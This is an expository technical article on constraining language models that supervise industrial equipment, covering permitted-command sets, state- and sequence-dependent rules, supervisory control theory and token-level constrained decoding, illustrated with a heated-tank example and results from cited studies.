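# Action whitelisting and constrained decoding for language-model control of industrial systems

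## Industrial control and where a language model can enter it

Action whitelisting limits an automated system to a fixed list of commands. Engineers have two main ways to impose such a list on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Constrained decoding excludes, at each step of generation, any piece of text that could not lead to a permitted command. A gate is separate software or hardware that releases or rejects each command after the model has generated it. Both methods now matter in practice because researchers are connecting language models to heaters, conveyors and other equipment, where an error in the text can cause the wrong physical movement.

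Conventional controllers do routine work very well but are hard to change. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes how, to turn a new operating instruction into running logic, engineers usually have to manually rework rules, supervisory layers or interlocks (fixed logic that blocks an action unless stated physical conditions hold). A language model can take the instruction as written. Faults are another reason to use one. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) point out in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* that operators have little practice with rare faults and must handle them under time pressure amid a flood of alarms.

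### The layers of a control system

One example is a tank of liquid with an inlet valve, an outlet valve and an electric heater. The heater has to stay under the surface, and it burns out if the level falls below 30%. One gauge measures the level and another measures the temperature.

The gauges are sensors. The valves and the heater are actuators, the devices that act on the process. In the control loop described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which compares it with a setpoint (the value the process should have) and calculates a correction for an actuator to carry out. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed, repeating cycle. If the tank were two degrees below its setpoint, the PLC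 would raise the heater power a little and repeat the cycle. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of models in control systems, reports that such inner loops run at millisecond rates. A much longer cycle would be adequate for a tank of water, which warms slowly, but not for a protective relay in an electrical substation.

A supervisory system above the PLCs collects readings and sends down new setpoints. On a single site, such as a refinery or a water treatment works, this is usually a distributed control system. Pipelines, power grids and railways, whose equipment is far apart, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field sites at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. In another, a railway's supervisory system can stop a train before it enters a flooded section.

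Operators watch the plant on screens, change setpoints and take manual control when necessary, responding within seconds or minutes. People cannot reliably meet the fastest timing requirements, which is one reason plants use automatic controllers. But NIST also calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations.

The safety system has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as a valve or a breaker. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, the system brings the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent. On the tank, it might be a second level sensor that cuts power to the heater at 35%, whatever the PLC or the operator has ordered. NIST describes safety systems as often independent of ordinary control, so that a control failure cannot disable them, though some newer products combine the two. A safety system must finish acting before the damage starts,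 so the speed it needs depends on the hazard. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, according to how reliably they must work.

### How long a model takes to answer

A language model belongs at the slow end of this range. Vyas and Mercangöz, at Imperial College London, timed one on a laboratory rig with two small heaters, one of them under a cooling fan. Their software called the model several times for each decision. One call proposed heater powers, others checked the proposal, and a failed check led to a revised request. Over 53 decisions on the physical rig, the mean time was 34 seconds and the range was 11 to 73, compared with a mean of 12 seconds on a simulated copy. They attribute the difference mainly to the heaters staying on while the model was generating. The temperature moved away from the value in the prompt, and this mismatch led to further rounds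 of revision.

In the same work, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini took roughly 2 to 4 seconds on average for a simpler job, finding a route through a diagram of plant states from a fault back to normal operation. A small Llama model on local hardware took up to 37 seconds, partly because it kept producing invalid routes.

These models are old, and a single short answer takes less time than a whole round of proposals and checks, so the figures are a poor guide to what a well-built system would achieve today. Their order of magnitude has held up better. Du and Chan still place most models at seconds to minutes, say a model built to drive robots can operate in under a second, and consider millisecond control infeasible.

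| Layer | Task | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| PLC with its sensors and actuators | Keeps a measurement at its setpoint | Milliseconds upwards |
| Supervisory system | Collects readings, sends setpoints | Seconds to about a minute |
| Operator | Watches, adjusts, takes over | Seconds to minutes |
| Safety system | Brings the plant to a safe state | Shorter than the hazard takes to do damage |
| Language model on the heater rig of Vyas and Mercangöz | Proposes heater powers | 11 to 73 seconds |

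The variation in delay matters as well as the mean, since an engineer can design around a known delay much more easily than around one that varies sevenfold. Cloud hosting makes the variation worse. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* identifies variable delay and the export of sensitive plant data as obstacles to cloud-hosted models in closed-loop industrial use, and investigates a small model suited to running on site.

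### Why the same request can yield different commands

A model does not produce a command in one piece. It produces tokens, each a word or part of a word, one at a time. From all the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from plant to action as a chain of functions, which in simplified form is $a = \varphi(F(P(s)))$. The function $P$ puts the plant's state $s$ into a prompt, the model $F$ turns the prompt into tokens, and $\varphi$ maps the tokens to an action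 $a$.

Suppose the text so far is HEATER and only two continuations have a meaningful chance of being chosen, 40 with a score of 2.0 and 50 with a score of 1.6. At a temperature of 1, random sampling produces HEATER 40 about 60% of the time and HEATER 50 about 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of HEATER 40 to 69%. At zero, the software skips sampling and takes the highest-scoring token, which should give the same answer every time, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this as true "at least theoretically".

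In practice the answer can still change. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can alter the last digits of a sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts an explanation by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, of how this affects users. A server processes each request in a batch with other users' current requests. The size of the batch affects how the hardware groups its additions, which changes the scores very slightly. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch the request joins. Usually the output stays the same. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one swap can alter the rest of the answer.

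A plant could remove that source of variation by running the model on its own server with fixed batches, but the benefit would be limited because live sensor readings rarely repeat exactly. In a University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) observes that even with repeatability solved, unpredictable inputs can still lead to unpredictable outcomes. For example, testing a prompt at a tank level of 41.2% does not establish how the model will respond at 41.3%.

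### Adviser, supervisor or direct controller

How much a varying answer matters depends on what the model's output is connected to. *From Detection to Action* (2026) reports that control research uses language models at levels ranging from direct choice of actions to high-level planning and supervision. A model acting as an adviser might tell an operator that the level is falling and the outlet valve might need closing, and the operator decides whether to act. A model acting as a supervisor sends setpoints or discrete commands to the control system, and the PLCs carry them out. A model acting as a direct controller is part of the feedback loop, where it might repeatedly read the temperature and set the heater power.

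Du and Chan divide the field into four roles instead of three, and say that the guarantees an engineer can offer grow weaker as the model moves closer to the fast loop. In the supervisory role they describe, the model's setpoint stays in force until the next answer arrives, and a conventional controller with a stability proof keeps the plant steady in the meantime. If a call to the model times out, the plant keeps running on a setpoint based on out-of-date readings, a problem that control engineers already know how to analyse as a delay.

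Supervision protects the plant quite well against a slow model but less well against a wrong one, because the inner loop will track a bad setpoint as closely as a good one. Du and Chan's mathematics for this case assumes that the model's errors stay within some bound with known probability. They present it as a design template, not a theorem, and regard the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The plant therefore needs another safeguard against wrong setpoints, and a list of permitted commands is one candidate.

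The case for direct control by a language model is weaker. The Imperial College rig is an example of direct control, and even its builders suggest that models should first enter real plants as non-critical advisers. Xia adds that ordinary PLC control remains more efficient and more reliable for simple, repetitive tasks with few operating situations. Holding a temperature steady is one such task. Models are more useful where there are too many situations to list in advance, which is mostly the case in supervisory work.

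### From text to a moving conveyor

*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a supervisor of this kind built on a laboratory production system in Stuttgart. PLCs ran the equipment. A digital twin, software that keeps an up-to-date copy of the equipment's state, provided functions that other programs could call, such as one that runs a conveyor in a given direction for a given number of seconds.

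A user might ask for a white plastic cylinder from storage. One instance of the model, the manager, breaks the request into subtasks and assigns them to operators, further instances that each control one automation module (a piece of equipment such as the storage station). When a carrier reaches a proximity sensor at the end of a conveyor, software turns the changed signal into a line of text with a time stamp and adds it to an event log. The operator's prompt then combines several things:

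- its role and a description of the module's sensors and actuators
- the functions it may call
- a standard operating procedure, in plain language, for routine situations
- the recent events that concern this module

The model answers in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with two fields. The first is a short reason, here that a carrier has arrived and transport should begin. The second is the command, `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`. Software extracts the command and calls the function, which runs the conveyor forward for 13 seconds. The resulting sensor events enter the log for the next prompt.

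This design lists the permitted functions in the prompt. A prompt changes the probabilities of tokens, often very strongly, but sets none of them to zero. The model could still call a function that does not exist, and the call would presumably fail. It could also call the right function with the wrong duration, such as 1,300 seconds.

Xia and colleagues tested the commands against 100 reference cases, 68 of them routine and 32 unexpected, such as faults and abnormal requests. GPT-4o matched the reference in every routine case but only 41% of the unexpected ones, or 81% overall. Any other command counted as wrong, even a well-formed call to a real function. After further training the model matched all 100, but apparently on the same cases it had trained on, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle new situations. The researchers conclude that a system with less than 100%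 accuracy is not fully reliable for direct control, and suggest that it could propose actions for a human supervisor to approve.

### Sixteen commands for a tank

The permitted set for the heated tank can consist of sixteen commands. Four open or close the inlet or outlet valve, eleven set the heater to a level from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and the last, HOLD, leaves everything as it is. A mask or a gate could enforce this set exactly, so a request to run something for 1,300 seconds would never reach the equipment.

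Suppose the tank has no separate safety system to cut the heater's power, the level is at 32%, the heater is on and the inlet is shut. OPEN OUTLET is on the list, and it will drain the tank past the point where the heater burns out. If the outlet is already open, HOLD will do the same. Limiting a model to the list guarantees that no other command will reach the tank. What else does it guarantee about the tank? And could a certifier, whose approval a safety-critical plant or railway may need before it can operate, accept that guarantee?

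## Defining the set of permitted commands

A list of sixteen commands guarantees little about the tank because it doesn't account for the water level or the order of the commands. Engineers can add rules for both. In all, a permitted set can restrict a model's output in five ways, each stricter than the one before.

| Restriction | Refuses | Still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed syntax | "Lower the heat a little" | OPEN DRAWBRIDGE |
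| Known verbs and equipment names | OPEN DRAWBRIDGE | HEATER 5000 |
| Parameter ranges | HEATER 5000 | HEATER 50 with the level at 25% |
| State-dependent permission | HEATER 50 with the level at 25% | HEATER 50 at 58% with the outlet open |
| Rules on sequences | HEATER 50 at 58% with the outlet open | HEATER 50 at 58% while the tank leaks |

### From any text to sixteen commands

Syntax is the easiest restriction to satisfy. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a few lines of control code from each of 60 descriptions and made no syntax errors. Every failure came from misreading the description, which a syntax check can't detect.

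A list of permitted function names excludes commands that aren't on it, such as one to operate a drawbridge, but ranges for the arguments are needed to exclude an absurd heater power. Many systems check more than the name without limiting the values. The Stuttgart agents that Xia describes generate commands that conform to a schema, but a schema that specified only function names and argument types would still accept a conveyor run of 1,300 seconds.

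With all three restrictions in force, what remains is a fixed set, written $A$:

$$A = \{\text{OPEN/CLOSE INLET},\ \text{OPEN/CLOSE OUTLET},\ \text{HEATER } 0, 10, \dots, 100,\ \text{HOLD}\}, \qquad |A| = 16$$

Range limits check each value separately, so they can miss dangerous combinations. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a simulation study in which a model proposes setpoints for a distillation column, warns that a pair of setpoints that looks reasonable can make the plant unsafe a few cycles later.

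### Permission that depends on the state

The same command can be harmless at one water level and destructive at another. Let $x$ be the current state of the tank, including its level, and attach to each command $a$ a condition $c_a$. The state-dependent set is then

$$A(x) = \{a \in A : c_a(x) \text{ is true}\}$$

Control theorists already use rules of this form. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) calls them state-event invariant expressions, conditions on the plant's state that must hold before an event may occur. Railway interlocking works the same way, keeping a signal at stop unless the route ahead is set and clear.

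If OPEN OUTLET and the ten heater levels above zero each require a water level of at least 40%, then at 32% $A(x)$ shrinks to five commands: OPEN INLET, CLOSE INLET, CLOSE OUTLET, HEATER 0 and HOLD. This excludes the OPEN OUTLET command that would have drained the tank.

The whitelist still permits HOLD, which does nothing to close an outlet that is already open. Removing HOLD would not help, because sending no command also leaves the outlet open, and a whitelist cannot make the model send the command to close it.

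A mask or a gate can enforce $A(x)$, but if the set is calculated from the level in the prompt, it may be wrong by the time a slow model's command arrives. A gate can at least take a new reading before releasing the command.

### Rules on sequences

Sixteen commands can form $16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576$ different sequences of five. Some of these sequences are dangerous even though $A(x)$ permits each command when it is sent.

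In one example, a tank starts at 70% with the inlet shut and the heater off. An open outlet lowers the level by 6 percentage points a minute, and the model sends a command every two minutes. It sends OPEN OUTLET at 70% and HEATER 50 at 58%, both above the 40% threshold. It then sends HOLD at 46%, 34% and 22%, and the heater burns out between the second and third HOLD.

Engineers often write rules about order in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. Let HEAT stand for any heater level above zero, $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", and $\mathbf{W}$ for "unless and until". Two formulas then keep heating and draining apart:

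$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{OPEN OUTLET} \rightarrow (\neg\text{HEAT}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{CLOSE OUTLET}))$$

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{HEAT} \rightarrow (\neg\text{OPEN OUTLET}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{HEATER 0}))$$

The heater cannot be on and the outlet open at the same time.

Software can enforce these rules without inspecting a million sequences by converting the formulas into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as commands arrive. Here it needs three states: everything off, outlet open, and heater on. If the tank starts with everything off, the rules exclude 272,420 of the five-command sequences, about 26%, and leave 776,156. In effect, the automaton adds a memory of earlier commands to the state $x$. If the valve's position is measured, the measurement is better than this memory, because a valve can stick.

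An early use of such rules with a language model was in robotics. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) collected prohibitions for a household robot in plain English, for example that it must not pick up a book before switching on the coffee machine. GPT-4 translated each one into temporal logic, experts checked the formulas, and software combined them into one automaton. GPT-4 also planned the robot's actions. Whenever it proposed a step that broke a rule, the software rejected the step and gave the reason in the next prompt.

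The tests covered 20 tasks in a simulated home, with one to five rules each. When the rules were only in the prompt, the robot obeyed them in 56% of runs. With the automaton and expert-checked formulas, it obeyed them in 100% of runs and completed 98% of the tasks. Without the expert check, compliance fell to 84% in a test of moving between rooms and 94% in a test of handling objects. A real four-legged robot given more than five rules never obeyed all of them when they were only in the prompt, though that trial covered only two tasks.

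Current models would probably follow prompts better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The 100% compliance rate is less likely to change with newer models because it comes from the automaton, not the model. But it only measures compliance with the rules as written, and it depends on correct formulas and accurate information about the surroundings.

Some of the robot's rules were obligations, such as having to visit the television at some point after passing through the hallway. The software enforced these by preventing the robot from finishing until it had met them. A plant has no finish point, so a rule like "close the outlet eventually" is never broken at any particular moment unless it has a deadline. For a draining tank, that deadline needs to be in seconds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which extends temporal rules to software agents, instead measures time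 in agent actions, so "next" means the next action, however long it takes to come.

### Events that no rule can forbid

So far the rules for the tank have come from common sense. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, provides a way to calculate them. Their 1989 paper, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, treats a plant as a source of events. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as the start of a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. In the tank example, the model's commands are controllable events and a fall in the level is an uncontrollable one.

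After each event, the supervisor looks at the history and decides which controllable events to allow next. Let $L$ be all the histories that are physically possible, $K$ the ones the engineer wants to allow, $\overline{K}$ those histories together with all their beginnings, and $E_u$ the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce $K$ only if

$$\overline{K}E_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

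A specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn acceptable plant behaviour into unacceptable behaviour. A specification that fails this test still has a unique largest controllable part, which may be empty, and the supervisor that enforces this part is the most permissive possible.

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) do a version of the calculation by repeated deletion. Suppose the tank's inlet stays shut and its level is divided into three bands (above 40%, from 30 to 40%, and below 30%). With the heater on or off and the outlet open or shut, there are twelve states.

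1. Delete the two states in which the heater is on below 30%.
2. Delete the state with the heater on, the outlet open and the level between 30 and 40%, because the level can fall into a deleted state without any command.
3. Delete the same combination above 40%, because it leads to the state that step 2 removed.

Eight states remain, and the supervisor permits any command that keeps the tank in one of them. The heater is on in only two, both with the outlet shut. The calculation therefore yields the two temporal formulas without anyone having to identify the dangerous sequence first. Unlike the 40% threshold, the supervisor also allows heating at 35% when the outlet is shut.

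Suppose the tank can leak, so the level can fall at any time. The same deletions then remove every state with the heater on, and the resulting supervisor is safe but never heats any water. The basic theory models the order of events but not their timing, so the supervisor must be safe even if the tank empties before the next command.

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) removes part of this limitation by letting the supervisor force certain events to happen before uncontrollable ones. If the supervisor can force HEATER 0 as soon as the level reaches 40%, heating becomes acceptable again, even with a leak. This works only if the forced command takes effect faster than the water falls. A language model is too slow and too variable to guarantee this, so a PLC or a safety system should do the forcing.

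A supervisor can meet a safety requirement by refusing every command, so Ramadge and Wonham also want it to be nonblocking, meaning that the plant can still complete its task from every point it can reach. They show that two nonblocking supervisors can block when combined. For example, one engineer might forbid heating a tank until someone has flushed it through the outlet, while another forbids opening the outlet until the water reaches 60 °C, so that customers never receive cold water. Either rule works alone, but with both in force, a tank of cold water can be neither heated nor drained.

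Software can look for such deadlocks, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of components. Ten independent tanks with twelve states each have $12^{10}$ joint states, about 62 billion. Ramadge and Wonham suggest checking rules in modules, which takes less computation when the modules do not conflict.

Gu and Zhu apply the theory to language models that call software tools, treating the tools' results as the uncontrollable events. They prove that safety in the calculation guarantees safety in the running system under four assumptions, which also apply readily to a plant. First, the recorded starting state must be correct. Second, the record must stay accurate as events happen. Third, the list of forbidden states must include every dangerous one. Fourth, no command or outside event may bypass the supervisor. A stuck valve that the software records as shut would violate the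 second assumption, and a technician's laptop connected directly to the PLC would violate the fourth.

They also find that the most permissive supervisor can cause arbitrarily more retries than a stricter one, because it lets the model reach a point where its likely next proposal is forbidden. A classical plant does nothing when a supervisor disables an event, but a language model receives a refusal and tries again, which requires another call. Retries already added to the delay on the Imperial College heater rig, so a somewhat stricter set of permitted commands may make the controller faster.

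### Older restrictions in industry

Industry limited the commands that machines could receive long before language models. Modbus, a widely used protocol for industrial equipment, puts a function code in each message. Code 3, for example, reads stored values from a device, and code 6 writes a single value. A firewall that inspects these codes can let an office computer read the tank's level but block it from changing anything. Some firewalls also inspect the address and the value, and could accept writes only to the heater's address and only with values from 0 to 100. Such a filter restricts names and ranges but does not usually check the water level, so it enforces something close to $A$ but not $A(x)$.

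Safety controllers, the programmable devices that run emergency stops and similar functions, provide a second precedent. Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?* explains that manufacturers limit the instructions available on them to make each program predictable and therefore easier to validate. Engineers may use simple logic such as AND, OR and NOT, along with basic timers and counters. Manufacturers typically exclude floating-point arithmetic, some timers and external libraries that nobody can fully verify.

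A restricted instruction set for engineers is only partly comparable to a language model's set of permitted commands. The instruction set limits how an engineer writes a program, and the engineer tests the finished program before it runs, whereas the model composes a new sequence of commands while the plant is running. Simple instructions also do not ensure a correct program, since a few ANDs and NOTs are enough to open the wrong valve.

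### Where the rules come from

The rules should come from a hazard analysis. In a common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant one part at a time and asks what would happen if a quantity were too high, too low, absent or reversed. For the tank, "level too low" has causes (an open outlet, a shut inlet, a leak) and a consequence (a burnt-out heater). The team can write a rule for each cause that a command can produce. No restriction on commands can stop a leak, so the leak is a reason to add an independent cut-off.

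The distillation benchmark requires a constraint and a margin for every intervention. For the tank, the constraint is that the level must stay above 30%, where the heater burns out. Suppose the gauge can read 2 points too high and a correction can take 73 seconds to arrive, as the slowest decision on the heater rig did. If the level falls 6 points a minute, it drops 7.3 points in that time. The threshold for intervening must therefore be at least $30 + 2 + 7.3 = 39.3\%$, which rounds up to 40%. This margin allows for one late correction, but the heater can still burn out if the model never sends one.

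The people responsible for the hazard analysis should own the rules, and those who write the prompts shouldn't be able to change them on their own. A language model can help draft the rules, but the safety chip's results are a reason to have an expert check every formula. The unchecked translations also lowered the task completion rate, to 76% in the room test, because a wrong rule can forbid a necessary action as well as permit a dangerous one.

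A change to the plant can make a rule wrong even though its text stays the same. If a maintenance crew fits a larger outlet valve that drains the tank twice as fast, the level falls 14.6 points in 73 seconds and the threshold should rise to about 47%. The old 40% rule would still load and run. Process plants usually have a management-of-change procedure, under which engineers review the safety consequences of a modification before it goes into service. This review has to cover the permitted set and the software that links each command to a device. Gu and Zhu consider that link the most error-prone part in practice.

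Some changes can be detected because they cause events that the calculation did not allow for. In Gu and Zhu's design, when the software observes such an event, it stops accepting commands and calls a person. On the tank, the event could be a falling level while the outlet is shut. But refusing all further commands leaves the heater on, so a plant would also need a fallback that turns it off.

### A small set or a sufficient one

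Small sets are easier to check. With sixteen commands and twelve states, a reviewer has 192 combinations of command and state to consider. If the heater accepted every whole percentage, the set would grow to 106 commands, and the number of possible five-command sequences would grow to about 13 billion. The finer settings would improve control very little because the water temperature changes slowly.

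A small set of permitted commands may lack one that is needed in an emergency. Suppose the heater's switch jams on, so that HEATER 0 has no effect, and the tank is 95% full. Adding cold water would delay boiling, but a sensible rule against overflow forbids OPEN INLET above 90%, even though spilling some water would be better than letting the tank boil.

The set of permitted commands can be very small. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained a controller in simulation by trial and error. The controller was not a language model, but the question of which actions to permit is the same. According to the appendix, it could only do nothing or disconnect a single transmission line, which makes 60 actions on a grid with 59 lines. If so, it could not reconnect a line it had disconnected or change a generator's output, which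 are ordinary ways to relieve an overload. However, the main text lists both as available actions, and the paper does not resolve the contradiction.

On a small grid with forced line outages, the full system, which also checked each action in a simulation, survived all 200 steps of every episode, while a plain learned controller averaged 50. On the large grid, the plain controller also survived all 200 steps, so that test provides little evidence about either the checks or the set. None of the tests appears to have isolated an emergency that only an action missing from the set could solve. Malik acknowledges that the predefined set may limit performance in "highly dynamic or unconventional scenarios".

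Operators can reduce the problem if the whitelist restricts only the model, since a person could still open the inlet at 95%. This works well when the model handles routine work, but less well when the plant brought it in to help with rare faults. Those faults are the most likely to require an unlisted command, and operators have the least practice and time to deal with them.

### Goals and procedures instead of commands

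A designer can also let the model pick a goal and have conventional software work out the commands, as in the supervisory role that Du and Chan describe. A permitted set is still useful in this design, but it consists of setpoints or modes.

Bayat and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written description of an area with obstacles and a target, and asked it for a formal statement of the problem instead of a route. A program called Dionysos then built the controller. It divides the space into a grid of cells, calculates every cell the vehicle could reach from each cell under each control input, and searches for a strategy that reaches the target without touching an obstacle. The strategy is sound if the calculation of reachable cells is sound.

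GPT-4o solved 4 of the 20 control problems when it tried to solve them directly. When it wrote the problem statement and a second instance of the model checked it, the system solved 16. A problem counted as solved if the result was correct for at least one of three phrasings, and only 10 problems were correct for all three. The researchers stopped the exchange between writer and checker after two rounds. In longer exchanges, the writer sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass.

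The risk has moved to the problem statement that the model writes. In one of the remaining errors, the model misplaced the obstacles, and a controller built on that statement can be provably safe with respect to obstacles that are not there. The mathematical guarantee covers the problem the model wrote, which may not be the one the user described. Bayat and colleagues accept that their approach as a whole has no formal guarantee.

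Verified procedures avoid much of this because engineers write them in advance. The tank might have three procedures, FILL, HEAT and DRAIN. DRAIN would turn the heater off, confirm that it is off, open the outlet and close it again at 45%. Three procedures give only 243 sequences of five, and engineers fix the order of steps inside each procedure. They still have to decide what happens when the model calls DRAIN halfway through HEAT, so each procedure needs entry conditions, which define another, smaller $A(x)$. The jammed heater at 95% is no easier to handle unless somebody foresaw it and wrote a fourth procedure.

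## Constrained decoding: how it works and how it changes the model's choice

Constrained decoding enforces the engineers' set of permitted commands while the model is generating, so a command outside the set never appears in the output. But excluding some commands also changes how often the model produces the others, and in a bad case the model can output a command to fill a tank when it would otherwise have output one to drain it.

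### One command, token by token

When the heated tank is at 32%, the state-dependent rules allow five of its sixteen commands: OPEN INLET, CLOSE INLET, CLOSE OUTLET, HEATER 0 and HOLD. For brevity, this example treats every word and number as a single token.

Before the model starts, the software compiles the five commands into a finite automaton. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, define this as a set of states, an alphabet of tokens, a rule for moving between states, a start state and one or more accepting states. A text is permitted if its tokens lead from the start to an accepting state. The automaton for the tank has one accepting state and five others:

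| State | Tokens that can follow |
|---|---|
| Start | OPEN, CLOSE, HEATER, HOLD |
| After OPEN | INLET |
| After CLOSE | INLET, OUTLET |
| After HEATER | 0 |
| Command complete | End marker |

The end marker is a special token that finishes the output. The software then repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software finds the tokens that still allow a permitted command to be completed. All the others form the mask.
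3. It sets the probability of every masked token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It draws a token, appends it to the output and moves the automaton to its next state.

Let $y$ be the output so far and $C(y)$ the tokens that may follow it. In the form that *AdapTrack* (2025) gives, the masked distribution is

$$P_{\text{mask}}(v \mid y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(v \mid y)}{\sum_{u \in C(y)} P(u \mid y)} & \text{if } v \in C(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

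Suppose the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.50 for "The" (the start of a sentence about the tank), 0.25 for CLOSE, 0.10 for OPEN, 0.10 for HEATER and 0.05 for HOLD. The mask removes "The", and the other four add up to 0.50. Dividing each by this sum gives CLOSE 0.50, OPEN 0.20, HEATER 0.20 and HOLD 0.10. Suppose the software draws CLOSE, and the model's next probabilities are 0.90 for OUTLET, 0.06 for INLET and 0.04 for "the". Removing "the" and rescaling gives OUTLET 0.94 and INLET 0.06. If the software draws OUTLET, only the end marker is allowed next, and the command is CLOSE OUTLET.

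An automaton is enough for any finite list of commands. Nested formats, such as JSON objects inside other objects, need a context-free grammar because the software must track how many brackets are open. Among the common tools, Outlines uses regular expressions (text patterns that compile into automata), while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, according to Dang and Ermon.

Software can also derive the constraint from existing documentation. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) translated the machine-readable specifications of web services into regular expressions. They tested models on 395 requests to services such as Slack and Google Calendar. A mask built from these expressions eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments, though a legal call can still be the wrong one. The average number of correct calls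 rose by 209% and 143% in two versions of the test. These increases are large partly because the models got most of the calls wrong without the mask.

### Split words, dead ends and unfinished output

Tokens in real vocabularies don't always match whole commands. A model may split OUTLET into OUT and LET, and may have one token for 10 and another for 100, so the same command can have several token sequences. The software must either accept all of them or choose one as the standard. It must also handle text that has more than one reading. After HEATER 10, the number may be complete or may continue to 100. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps every such reading and excludes a token only if none of them allows it.

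The same ambiguity makes truncated output dangerous. If the model is generating HEATER 100 and reaches its token limit after HEATER 10, the truncated text is still a permitted command, but for a tenth of the intended power. Software should therefore discard any output that lacks the end marker.

Constrained decoding can produce output that repeats endlessly and never reaches an end marker. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports this as a general failure of the method, more common with smaller models. It can't happen with a list of tank commands, because the longest command is only a few tokens long. A JSON command with a free-text field for the reason needs a maximum length on that field to prevent it.

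Everything depends on the test in step 2. Nagy and colleagues call a partial output $\omega$ completable under a constraint $\Phi$ if some continuation $\omega'$ makes the whole text permitted:

$$\text{completable}(\omega, \Phi) = \exists\, \omega' .\ \Phi(\omega\omega')$$

The software that runs this test is called a monitor. A monitor is sound if every partial output it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable partial output. A monitor for sixteen commands can easily be both. For rules about the meaning of a program, the test is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case and designers have to approximate.

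An incomplete monitor blocks some permitted outputs, while an unsound one lets the model begin a text that has no permitted ending. A final check of the finished text still blocks anything forbidden, so any output is safe in the narrow sense that it obeys the rules, but there may be no output at all.

Nagy and colleagues saw dead ends in code generation when a model declared a variable as constant and the program later needed to change it. The monitor correctly blocked the change, but the declaration was already part of the text. The model usually could not recover, and filled the remaining space with comments, blank lines or uselessly nested arithmetic until time ran out. If a controller runs out of time, no command arrives, so a plant that uses constrained decoding still needs a fallback.

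### What masking costs in time

For a short list of commands, the software can compute every mask in advance, and each step then needs little more than a table lookup. Richer rules take longer. ChopChop added 49 to 173 milliseconds per token to CodeLlama-13B, which needed 81 milliseconds per token without it. With two smaller models, it added up to 564 milliseconds per token. The researchers describe their software as relatively unoptimised and suggest adding a fast syntax filter.

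Step 2 also assumes that the model writes text from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once. For the tank, OPEN INLET and HEATER 50 might both be permitted, but independent draws for the two positions could produce HEATER INLET. Dang and Ermon solve this by using the automaton to sample all the positions jointly. On a test of function calls, their method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when it took the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

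### Rules about meaning

A grammar can require brackets to match, but it can't require a program to use only variables that exist. ChopChop enforces rules of the second kind by checking whether the partial text can still be completed into a program that satisfies them. In one example, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After 1+2, ChopChop excludes a plus sign, because that would make the even number 2 part of the sum. It allows another 2, because the text could still become 1+221.

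In the main experiment, three models each wrote 72 TypeScript programs at each of five temperatures, or 1,080 in all. Without constraints, 72% of the programs compiled, compared with 86% under ChopChop's type rules. Using only a grammar lowered the share to 60%, because the grammar covered a small part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. An earlier decoder built specifically for TypeScript reached 96%, partly because it covered more of the language.

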